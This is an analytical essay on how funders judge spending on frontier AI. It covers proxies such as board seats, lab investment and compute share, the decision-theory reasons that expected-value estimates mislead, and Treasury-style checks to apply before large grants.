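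Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, though he is describing his own company. In September 2026, before any law required it, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The White House accord later that month recommended similar steps to the whole industry, which is some evidence that a leading company can set an example. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader benefits from rules that preserve current positions, so its support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of caution than support from a company that would lose by it.

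Having fewer frontier developers should make agreements easier and leave fewer chances for an accident. If each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with ten developers and 10 percent with five. But having fewer developers also makes it easier for a small group to seize power. The first researcher above put the chance of that at 24 percent if AI research is automated in 2027. A funder who helps close or merge AI companies could therefore increase the risk of a power grab by more than they reduce the risk of an accident.

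The number of companies building models near the frontier seems to be rising, at least in China. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States that could build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American leaders and a changing group of dozens in China, though he seems to use a looser standard. Buying out or regulating a few companies would do less to limit the number of developers if newcomers can replace them this easily.

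A share of the world's compute is supposed to bring better models or, in Europe 2031's plan, bargaining power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, and that this should give it a lead of one to two years in models. Most estimates of the actual lead so far are shorter, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, other gaps in the export controls, and Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Building more chips to increase one country's share can also speed up AI everywhere.

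### Researchers, laws and public concern

Safety researchers and papers are the easiest proxies to count, and donors pay for them directly. More researchers should find more ways to make AI safe. But their work can also make AI more useful, as training models on people's ratings did, or persuade companies that it is safe to move faster. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that funders get little feedback on which strategies work because some of the dangers that concern them lie in the future.

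The existing evidence is not encouraging. METR attributed Anthropic's low risk mostly to its models' limited abilities, despite the company's years of safety research. A funder could learn more by asking whether developers use a new method, and whether it still works on stronger models, than by counting papers.

Laws and agreements can force every company to take precautions that none would take alone. They can also do harm if a weak rule replaces a stronger one or gives people false confidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord covers board oversight and audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Someone counting agreements would record it as a success, but in Gan's model, audits without a limit on speed leave most of the danger in place.

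Public concern is supposed to make politicians act, but it can also convince people that AI is powerful enough to be worth building or investing in. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first backer. A government could likewise start its own race after hearing how much AI might change the balance of power. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that the United States and China were voicing concern about AI's risks while still racing to build stronger models. Concern may be necessary for a slowdown, but it has not been enough so far.

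### How the proxies have performed

A proxy can fail because the money does not change it, or because changing it does not improve the final outcome. The table separates these two failures for the funding decisions and proposals in the earlier sections.

| Funding decision or proposal | Proxy | Has the proxy moved as hoped? | How well has its link to the final outcome held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI | A board seat | Yes, for about four years | Poorly. The board fired Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days |
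| Early investment in Anthropic | A careful company's lead | Yes, although other investors might have paid for it | Disputed. Rivals copied some safety policies, but the company also added to the race |
| Europe 2031's data centres | Europe's share of world compute | Not built | Untested. The American order of June 2026 applied to foreign users wherever the servers were |
| Spending to speed up AI | An earlier date for advanced AI | Nobody has measured a donor's effect | Untested. In Bostrom's model, the result depends more on a pause before full deployment |
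| PauseAI | Public support and protest turnout | Growing, but still small | No clear effect on policy so far |
| Donations to Alex Bores | A seat in Congress | No, he lost the primary | Weaker than donors assumed, because the winner also campaigned on AI safety |
| Safety groups' spending in the 2026 midterms | Election wins | Partly, but many candidates would have won or lost anyway | Too early to tell, since the new Congress has not yet met |
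| Grants to AI safety nonprofits | Researchers and papers | Yes, funding has grown quickly | Unmeasured. Nobody knows how much risk each grant removes |

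## Why the estimates are unreliable

Donors to AI safety nonprofits have to guess how much risk their grants remove. The invented rate used earlier makes such grants 40 times as good as the health charities GiveWell recommends. A donor who believed that figure might move all their giving to AI safety. Charity evaluators and philosophers have found reasons to distrust such figures even when honest, careful people produce them.

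### Pulling rough estimates toward a prior

Karnofsky set out one reason in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant, because three good reviews could easily be luck. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or 3.97, under that rule, and the older one would score 4.70.

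The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what a person expects before seeing the evidence. A donor's prior might come from how much good similar grants have done. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best combined figure is an average that gives each one a weight of 1 divided by its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

Adjusted value = (prior mean / prior variance + estimate / error variance) / (1 / prior variance + 1 / error variance)

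Take a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The adjusted value is

(1 + 1,000/1,000,000) / (1 + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1.001

With the same prior, an estimate that AI safety is 40 times as good as the health charities, give or take 40, changes almost nothing. The adjusted estimate is that AI safety is 1.02 times as good.

Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, commented at the time that "Expected value as a goal is fine", but that writing down the probabilities and payoffs often misleads people. Karnofsky also warned against applying rough discounts to an estimate. Someone who allows a 90 percent chance that an estimate of 1,000 is worthless still values the project at 100, about a hundred times the adjusted value above.

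The usual reply is that the bell curve is the wrong prior. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, an essay answering Karnofsky, points out that under a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Exceptional opportunities are more common than that, since vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones.

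A heavy-tailed prior allows for more extreme values. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes such a prior for experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where most changes did very little and a few did a lot. The last column below uses the same tail shape, centred on 1.

| Estimate | Adjusted value with a normal prior | Adjusted value with a heavy-tailed prior |
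|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ± 1,000 | 1.001 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 ± 100 | 1.1 | 976 |
| 1,000 ± 10 | 10.9 | 1,000 |

Heavy tails make a large estimate credible only if the estimate is also fairly precise. Estimates of what AI funding achieves are usually too imprecise to meet that condition.

A better defence of rough estimates is that they usually come from multiplying several guesses, so they are more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten than by a fixed amount. If the prior has a median of 1, the estimate is 1,000, and each is typically off by a factor of ten, the adjusted median is about 32, which is far below 1,000 but still a strong reason to fund the project.

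The essay treats estimates for existential risk projects as either right or worthless. A project estimated to be 1,000 times as valuable as an ordinary grant is then the better choice if the estimate has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Karnofsky answered that rough calculations would have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which worked out. The essay replies that a few failures are only moderate evidence against projects that were expected to fail nine times out of ten.

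Donors can also adjust an estimate too much. If the person who made it has already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, a donor who lowers it again counts the same doubt twice. Donors therefore need to know how someone reached a figure, which is impossible when nobody publishes one. Karnofsky preferred an openly stated intuition to a very rough formula, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 case for funding OpenAI followed that preference, so outsiders had no figure to adjust.

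### Cluelessness

Adjusting toward a positive prior makes an estimate smaller but leaves it positive. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines cases in which people cannot tell whether an action does good or harm.

Some of these cases are harmless. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and therefore everything those children do. These effects will probably outweigh the help, and they will not cancel out. If an action had 10,000 side effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total would be about 80 units away from zero on average. But any such effect, such as the rise of a dictator, is just as plausible a result of not helping the woman as of helping her, so the side effects add nothing to the expected value and the helper can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

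In complex cluelessness, there are real, asymmetrical arguments on both sides, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. The nets save children, which changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad.

AI funding is complex in this sense. One argument is that Anthropic needs large models for safety research, and another is that its models make rivals hurry. These arguments are not symmetrical, and nothing about them justifies giving each an equal chance of being the stronger.

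One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The invented grant that first illustrated expected value is worth between +2.5 and −0.5 units if its risk of loss is between 5 and 7 percent, while keeping the money is worth zero. Greaves considers three rules for such choices:

- A liberal rule allows any option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. The funder may make the grant or keep the money.
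- A restrictive rule allows an option only if no other is better at any probability in the range. It forbids both making the grant and keeping the money, though the funder has to do one or the other.
- Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is allowed. Greaves thinks this best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

A range of probabilities can still help a funder reject bad options. If another grant is certain to be worth 1 unit, then at every probability in the range it is better than keeping the money, so the liberal rule no longer allows the funder to keep it.

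A range of probabilities does not help with outcomes that nobody has thought of. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, it could hardly have listed the founding of Anthropic as a possible outcome. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that such gaps are normal. He finds three important factors missing from well-known estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, and infers that others are probably missing too.

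If a grant's known effects are worth +2.5 units and its overlooked effects are typically worth 10 units in either direction, the chance that it does good overall is only about 60 percent. Its expected value is still +2.5 if the overlooked effects average zero, but falls to −0.5 if they average −3. Nobody can check which of these is right, because the calculation depends on effects they have not thought of.

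The best reply is that refusing to estimate is also a choice. A funder who keeps the money leaves AI to other investors and governments, with results that are just as hard to foresee. One reader of Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* says the paper's argument also seems to apply to self-interested decisions. Greaves agrees that everyday choices, such as whether to have children or which degree to take, raise the same problem, and that most people make them without becoming paralysed.

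A funder who settles on a best guess, as a sceptic might recommend, makes the decision depend on a number chosen only because it is in the middle of the range. For the grant above, that number is a 6 percent risk of loss, which gives an expected value of +1 and a reason to fund it. The reply shows that doing nothing is no safer than acting, but it provides no evidence about which is better.

### The unilateralist's curse

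Even if every funder makes an unbiased estimate, the projects that go ahead may be worse than their funders expect, because whoever funds a project is often the person who overestimated it the most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains the similar winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

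Imagine a project whose true value is −1. Each funder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and each funder backs the project if it seems to be worth more than zero. A single funder makes that mistake 16 percent of the time. If any one of ten funders can start the project alone, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 82 percent

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. Such people could share their evidence, require a higher estimate before acting, or vote. The table shows how different rules would affect this project and a good one worth +1.

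| Rule for ten funders | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act if their estimate is above 0 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone may act if their estimate is above 1 | 21% | 99.9% |
| At least six must vote in favour | 0.2% | 99% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 18% |

The last row shows the same curse in reverse, where any one person can block a good project by underestimating its value. Both forms apply to AI, because one investor can be enough to launch a new developer, while a treaty to slow development needs almost every major country. Even if everyone involved were trying to serve the common good, random errors in their estimates would produce too many AI companies and too few agreements to slow them down.

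Voting also works less well than the table suggests if the voters make the same mistakes. Ten funders who all rely on the same forums and advisers may act almost like one. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who think a technology is harmful often never acquire the ability to develop it, so a vote among those who can develop it is biased in its favour. A vote among investors in AI companies would have the same bias, because it would leave out people who thought the companies too dangerous to fund.

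Deference can block good projects too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends this kind of independence. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They also accept that unilateral action may have done good overall in the past, when most people were too deferential.

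Whether a funder should defer to other funders depends on how many others could act. If only one funder could support a project worth +1, raising the threshold for its estimated value from 0 to 1 cuts its chance of going ahead from 84 to 50 percent. Many AI safety nonprofits are close to having only one possible funder, since Coefficient Giving supplies about three quarters of the field's money. A new donor who funds only what Coefficient Giving approves would repeat all of its mistaken rejections. Investors in new AI companies have more reason for restraint, because many others can fund the same companies and a new competitor is hard to remove.

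### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Expected-value reasoning can let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh any ordinary good. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if the victim refuses. If the number is large enough, paying has the higher expected value, however unlikely the threat is.

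Arguments about extinction can have the same structure. Thorstad quotes a 2013 calculation by Bostrom that assumes at least 10¹⁶ future lives, which makes lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point worth 100 million lives. A billion dollars given to the health charities would save 200,000 lives. On Bostrom's assumption, the same money spent on AI safety would save more if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 50 billion. Nobody could distinguish an effect that small from zero, or from a slight increase in risk.

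Karnofsky's formula counters this reasoning. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with a standard deviation of X has an adjusted value of X / (X² + 1). An estimate of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger estimate deserves less weight. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for such cases.

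With a heavy-tailed prior, the answer depends on whether the probability of a benefit falls faster than its size grows. In an example from the essay answering Karnofsky, 1 charity in 1,000 can save at least 1,000 lives for a million dollars, and 1 in a million can save at least 100,000. The larger benefit is 100 times as big but 1,000 times less likely, so it starts with a tenth of the expected value. It would come out ahead if evidence favoured it by more than ten to one, and such evidence is hard but possible to get.

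Thorstad instead disputes how many future lives these calculations count. Many assume that if humanity avoids one catastrophe, it will survive for as long as the Earth is habitable, but other catastrophes could follow. At a constant extinction risk of r per century, humanity can expect to survive only (1 − r)/r more centuries, or four if r is 20 percent. The table assumes 10 billion lives per century and a billion-dollar programme that lowers the risk of extinction now by 1 in 40,000. With that reduction, the programme is as cost-effective as the health charities if only living people count.

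| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected future lives | Future lives saved by the programme |
|---|---|---|
| None for 500 million years | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.25 trillion |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 250 million |
| 1% | 10¹² | 25 million |
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1 million |

In the bottom row, future people count for only five times as much as the 8 billion alive today. Thorstad points out that people who stress how many dangers humanity faces therefore weaken the case for spending money on any one of them.

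Thorstad's other two corrections also lower the estimates. One accounts for when a programme reduces risk. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction must stay below about 2 in a million per century, and people today can do little about the risk in most of those centuries.

Thorstad applied this correction to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological threats. In one version of the estimate, the programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20 percent a century, the cost was $7,100 to $20,000. It was $35,000 to $100,000 once he assumed that the programme lowered risk only in the present century. He estimates that good health charities save a year of life for about $100.

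The remaining correction is that perhaps only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. Advanced AI makes that forecast doubtful, as Thorstad partly acknowledges, because digital minds could multiply much faster than people.

Defenders of the larger figures usually answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and considers it a striking claim that needs evidence. Even a 1 percent chance that it is true would raise the expected number of future lives back to 500 trillion, more than 10,000 times the figure in the bottom row. Nearly all the expected value would then depend on the 1 percent figure, which is a guess that nobody can test.

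If a funder tried to avoid fanaticism by ignoring any probability below some limit, such as 1 in a million, the result would depend on how the funder divided up the spending. A billion-dollar programme that lowers risk by 1 in 40,000 would count, but if it were split into 100 equal grants, none of them would count, because each would lower the risk by only 1 in 4 million.

AI funders' strongest answer is that they may not need tiny probabilities. When a critic called the case for AI risk work a form of Pascal's Mugging, the blog Slate Star Codex replied that the movement neither depends on that argument nor uses it often. In Gan's main scenario, an early month of slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by 3.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves about 250 million living people in expectation, without counting future generations.

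### Which funding decisions suffer most

Adjusting estimates toward a prior reduces those for political donations and safety grants the most, because their expected benefits come from multiplying several guesses. For example, a sceptical prior would greatly reduce Neyman's estimate for the Bores campaign, though it would not necessarily make it negative.

Cluelessness is worst for investments in a careful AI company. More research into Anthropic's finances would improve the profit estimate, but it would not settle whether the company makes the AI race safer or faster. Europe's proposed data centres have a similar problem, and the case for them also depends on a series of uncertain premises.

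Spending to speed up AI is most exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic funder can act without anyone else's consent. Cluelessness is also a problem, even for funders who count only living people, because an increase in extinction risk too small to measure would be enough to cancel the benefit.

Slowdown campaigns are vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse in reverse if they need a treaty that any major country can block. A national law is less vulnerable because fewer people have to agree to it. Thorstad's criticism seriously weakens the claim that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, but it barely affects the case for a delay of a few months.

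## What analysis should come before large spending

A funder cannot remove all these errors, but can look for them before spending. The funder should check more when the decision is larger or a mistake would do more harm. People argued about how much checking was enough in July 2026, when "Europe 2031" was persuading European policymakers.

### A fire alarm or a fire-safety report

In a response to *Europe 2031*, Sarah Weiler argued that a story calling for spending on this scale should state its assumptions and alternatives. Weiler listed several unstated assumptions, including that physical assets are the only real source of power. The story also treats the conflict as one between countries, when it could be between a few companies and everyone else.

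Weiler sketched two other stories that seemed just as plausible. In one, Europe weakens its standards to attract data centres and remains vulnerable to decisions made in Washington. In the other, advances at the frontier soon spread to other models, so losing access to the best ones does little damage.

A reader posting as EffectiveAdvocate replied that "The fire alarm is not the same as the fire-safety report." In EffectiveAdvocate's view, the story was meant to change minds, and its authors deliberately left out other AI risks. EffectiveAdvocate also asked whether the story had really reduced discussion of these questions or started more of it.

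The defender has a point, since few officials would have read a compute forecast without a story. The authors also published a summary, answers to common questions and the forecast itself, so a careful reader can find many of their assumptions. Weiler agreed with much of this but thought most readers would stop at the story, whose ending suggests that Europe already knows what to do.

The evidence about how the story affected discussion is mixed. It provoked long public critiques. Von Thun's *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* answered it with a rival story in which Europe "mistook dependence for pragmatism" and suffered for it. If writers can make opposite policies equally gripping, a gripping story is poor evidence for either. But Kaltheuner reports that the question at closed meetings changed within weeks from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get frontier models, no matter what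 it had to give up. After nearly every meeting, someone quietly told Kaltheuner they would like to understand the subject better.

Acting on a warning that may be false is reasonable when the response is inexpensive. "Europe 2031" gives a warning but also recommends a specific response, 34 GW of extra data centres. The warning is a good reason to fund an investigation at once, but construction on that scale also requires the investigation's findings.

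### Four existing standards

Suppose a donor is considering a $1 billion stake in a new AI company that promises to be careful. Funders and governments already have several methods for checking such a decision, and the donor would need much more evidence for some than for others.

A cost-effectiveness model like GiveWell's would require the donor to estimate the good done per dollar and subtract whatever would have happened anyway. To match the health charities GiveWell recommends, the billion-dollar stake would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000. Nobody can measure such a change, so the stake would probably fail GiveWell's test, as would most other AI spending. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016) describes the expected value of GiveWell's grants as relatively well known. Trying to estimate the stake's value would still give critics specific numbers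 to dispute.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires British officials who propose significant public spending to explain how the money will produce the result, describe what will happen without it, and compare a wide range of options. The shortlist must always include business as usual. For a donor, the other options might include safety research, outside evaluators and work on a pacing law.

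Officials also calculate switching values, the points at which one assumption makes an option no longer worth its cost. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an imaginary project with an estimated initial investment of £2 million, which stops being worthwhile if that investment reaches £2.582 million, 29 percent above the estimate. In the earlier example of Anthropic's effect on risk, a switching value was a third of a percentage point of added risk for each month of lost time.

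The Green Book also requires a correction for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* recommends how much to add to estimates, based on a 2002 review of large public projects. The last column below applies the upper cost figures to the earlier example of a European build-out that breaks even at a 30 percent chance of success.

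| Type of project | Upper addition to cost | Upper addition to building time | Break-even probability for the build-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% | 37% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% | 45% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% | 50% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 54% | 90% |

The earlier estimate of the probability that all five of Kaltheuner's premises hold, allowing for correlation, was 36 percent. That is enough to justify the build-out at its original price, but not after any of these additions. The upper figures may be too high for cloud companies that have built many data centres. The lower ends of the same ranges add only 2 to 10 percent.

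Officials can reduce the addition by dealing with specific risks. In another of the Treasury's examples, a £100 million project starts with an addition of £66 million. Its planners then spend £10 million to prevent a £30 million overrun, which lowers the total from £166 million to £146 million.

The Green Book has limits as a guide to AI. It counts benefits only to UK residents, who are less than 1 percent of the people whom extinction would kill. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists ineffectiveness at assessing transformational change among the problems to fix, and AI funders expect such change. The Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* also rejects any fixed ratio of benefits to costs as a threshold. Officials can therefore approve a project for benefits they cannot value in money, which is sensible but lets enthusiasts get around an unfavourable calculation.

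In **reference-class forecasting**, a planner compares the final costs of finished projects of the same kind with their forecasts, then raises the new estimate by enough to cover, say, eight out of ten of the past overruns. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who is known for this method, advised the British government on correcting transport estimates (Flyvbjerg, 2004, in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*). The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* calls the method an "outside view" because the correction comes from other projects, not from the planner's opinion of the new one.

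Such corrections seem to work for railways. Research for the Department for Transport found that estimates including additions and contingencies rose by only 7 percent on average as projects advanced, though the research left out the rail programme that began in 2014.

Planners can use past data centre projects to forecast the cost and completion date of a new one, but there are very few past cases of AI companies that set out to be careful. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all ended up racing, so a donor to a fourth such company should expect it to race too, whatever its founders promise. Three cases are too few to settle whether that does more good than harm, and correcting only the cost and schedule estimates won't settle it either.

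Under "hits-based giving," which Karnofsky described in 2016, Open Philanthropy was willing to support projects that were more than 90 percent likely to fail, if the rare successes were large enough. It was also willing to accept weak evidence and side with a minority of experts. Karnofsky's main historical example was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved more than a billion people from starvation. A rule requiring strong evidence beforehand might have excluded that grant.

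Under this approach, the donor would need a best case with very large benefits and advice from someone who knows the field deeply. The donor would also study the worst plausible case, which Karnofsky used to decide how hard to look for counterarguments. Coefficient Giving's current version of *Hits-Based Giving* adds that the worst case must be acceptable. Its staff also forecast the chance of success and check their forecasts later.

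Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths with one that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation. But some failures do harm. In a comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a critic notes that a company is generally never worth less than nothing to its shareholders, whereas a grant can make matters worse, for example by intensifying competition among AI labs. If one in ten of the failures caused 5,000 deaths, the second grant would prevent only

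0.10 × 5,000 − 0.09 × 5,000 = 50 deaths

Hits-based giving also needs a record of which grants succeeded. In 2016, Wildeford proposed counting the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would do it. Coefficient Giving now describes several successes, including early support for David Baker's Nobel-winning work on protein design, and several disappointments, including malaria research that has not yet saved lives. It gives no overall success rate and does not list the OpenAI grant in either group.

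Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision, because compromise tends to remove unusual ideas. That approach suits a grant whose worst result is wasted money. For a new AI company, it risks the unilateralist's curse, in which one overly optimistic donor can go ahead with a harmful project alone. The donor should therefore be as ambitious as hits-based giving encourages, but also apply the Green Book's checks.

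### What it is worth to know more

The value of information is how much a decision's expected value rises if the funder learns something before choosing. Suppose a project has a 55 percent chance of being worth +1 and a 45 percent chance of being worth −1, after subtracting the opportunity cost. Funding it now is worth

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.10

With perfect knowledge, the funder would pay for the project only if it were good:

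0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55

Knowing more before funding the project is therefore worth up to 0.45, more than four times the 0.10 that the project is worth on thin analysis. Funding it on thin analysis is still better than doing nothing, which is worth zero, so Weiler's claim that action in an ill-considered direction is worse than no action at all is too strong here. But a funder who could have found out more gives up a much larger gain.

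Real studies make mistakes. If a study gives the right answer with probability a, whether the project is good or bad, and the funder follows its advice, the decision is worth

0.55 × a − 0.45 × (1 − a) = a − 0.45

A study that is right 80 percent of the time raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.35. One that is right 60 percent of the time raises it only to 0.15. A study that is right 55 percent of the time adds nothing, because the funder's own judgement is already that accurate.

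The table shows the maximum value of perfect knowledge, measured by the dollars needed to do the same amount of good elsewhere. In the table, a successful project produces a net gain equal to the sum spent.

| Sum spent | Chance that the project does harm | Loss if it does harm | Most that knowing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 45% | $10 million | $4.5 million |
| $1 billion | 45% | $1 billion | $450 million |
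| $1 billion | 45% | $100 million, because the funder can undo the rest | $45 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $1 billion | $50 million |

Analysis matters more when the sum is larger, when it is less clear whether the spending would do more good than harm, and when the decision would be harder to reverse. Uncertainty about only the size of the benefit matters less. If a project is certain to do more good than the alternative, a better estimate of how much more would not change a funder's decision about whether to fund it.

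This also explains when weak evidence is acceptable. Knowing the result beforehand would save money but no extra lives in Karnofsky's original example, while it would save 450 lives in the version with harmful failures.

A funder can also learn by starting small. Suppose the first tenth of the money reveals whether the project is good with 80 percent accuracy, and that gains and losses grow in proportion to spending. Paying a tenth and then deciding about the rest is worth

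0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.325

That is nearly as good as an 80 percent accurate study of the whole project, and it lets work begin immediately. For projects that are hard to reverse, the Treasury similarly recommends using pilots to improve the estimates and designs that leave later choices open. But staging protects the funder only if most of the harm comes late. If founding another AI company is enough to make its rivals speed up, withholding the second payment will not slow them down again.

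### Requirements for a large decision

A small grant that is easy to stop may need only a page of reasoning. The Treasury likewise tells officials to match their effort to a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. For the $1 billion stake, the donor should have all of the following:

1. A written causal chain from the money to the final outcome, including the ways it could do harm. Open Philanthropy's case for funding OpenAI left out acceleration.
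2. A counterfactual that covers who else would pay, and what those people would do with their money if the donor paid instead.
3. A range for the expected value, including negative values unless the donor can explain why harm is very unlikely.
4. The inputs that would flip the sign, and the value at which each one does so. For Europe's data centres, one such input was the share of chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
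5. The best alternative use of the money, judged by the same assumptions.
6. Criticism from people who gain nothing if the donor goes ahead, with the donor's reply.
7. A public statement of conflicts of interest, including any shares in AI companies.
8. Payment in stages, with written rules for stopping before the first payment.
9. A date for a published review and the questions it will answer.

The first five require little more than honest estimates and a spreadsheet, so a funder should complete them for any large sum. The sixth and seventh matter most when it is unclear whether the spending would do more good than harm, because friendship or profit can then most easily determine the answer. If a decision is hard to reverse, the funder should satisfy the first seven before paying anything and rely less on the last two.

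Outside criticism can take little time or money. Weiler spent three or four hours on a response that identified several disputable premises in a plan for a continent. A donor could hire ten critics for a month for a tiny fraction of the $250 million that an 80 percent accurate study is worth on a billion-dollar decision. Some of the critics should oppose the whole strategy, because people who share a funder's outlook tend to make the same mistakes.

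Karnofsky's rules for conflicts of interest were reasonable. He wanted decision-makers to know about personal ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult staff who had no such ties. He also thought the foundation would miss some of its best grants if it excluded friends' advice. But in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. After that, outsiders could not tell how well it was following those rules. Europe 2031 is more open and lists its authors' affiliations. One author works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company also sells cloud computing. Readers can take this into account, though it does not prove bias.

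Stopping rules have to name something the funder can observe. The rule "make no further payment if the company drops its promise to pause" avoids the argument that "stop if the company becomes reckless" would cause. Such a rule would have applied to Anthropic in February 2026, but it would have had little force by then because Anthropic could raise money from many others. Conditions work best early, while the recipient still needs the next payment.

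The review should test the reason for the spending. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership formed through its OpenAI grant had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". That was the right question, but no answer seems to be public. Even a negative answer could have been useful to later investors in AI companies.

### When waiting costs too much

One objection is that AI moves too fast for this much analysis. Even a perfect analysis has no value if it arrives after the decision, and people who want to block a project can always ask for another study.

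The same 55 percent project shows how much delay a funder should accept. Suppose an 80 percent accurate study takes time, and waiting reduces the possible gain by a fraction d but leaves the possible loss unchanged. Studying first and acting now are equally good when

0.44 × (1 − d) − 0.09 = 0.10, so d ≈ 57 percent

The study is worth waiting for unless the delay removes more than about 57 percent of the possible gain. In Gan's main scenario, a month of slowdown is worth only 5 percent less at month 6 than at the start, and 56 percent less at month 15 than at month 12. A six-month study at the start is easy to justify, but by month 12 even a three-month study is barely worth the wait.

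A more confident funder should wait less. If the project has a 95 percent chance of being good, an 80 percent accurate study would not change the decision, because funding would still have positive expected value after a bad result, so waiting for the study would be a pure loss. However, funders in a hurry tend to feel 95 percent sure when the evidence supports only 55 percent confidence.

Acting quickly on little analysis is justified when the possible harm is small or easy to undo and the opportunity will disappear. Coefficient Giving once took a grant from proposal to approval in three days. Donating to Alex Bores on the day his campaign launched was also reasonable if Neyman's figures are right, because they imply that waiting would have cut a donation's value by 60 percent, and no single donor could do much harm. The same reasoning would support paying lawyers this week to read a bill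 that legislators will vote on next week.

A funder can prepare for such cases. It could let one person approve up to $10 million immediately, require a single page with a causal chain and a list of conflicts, and complete the review afterwards. It could also study likely decisions, such as what to support after a serious AI accident, before they become urgent.

Urgency is a weaker argument for the $1 billion stake. If other investors will take the shares while the donor spends three months deciding, the company will get its money anyway, and the donor loses mainly a possible profit. If nobody else will invest, the shares will probably still be available in three months, and the donor's decision may determine whether the world gets another AI competitor. In either case, the donor should take the three months unless profit is the main reason to invest.

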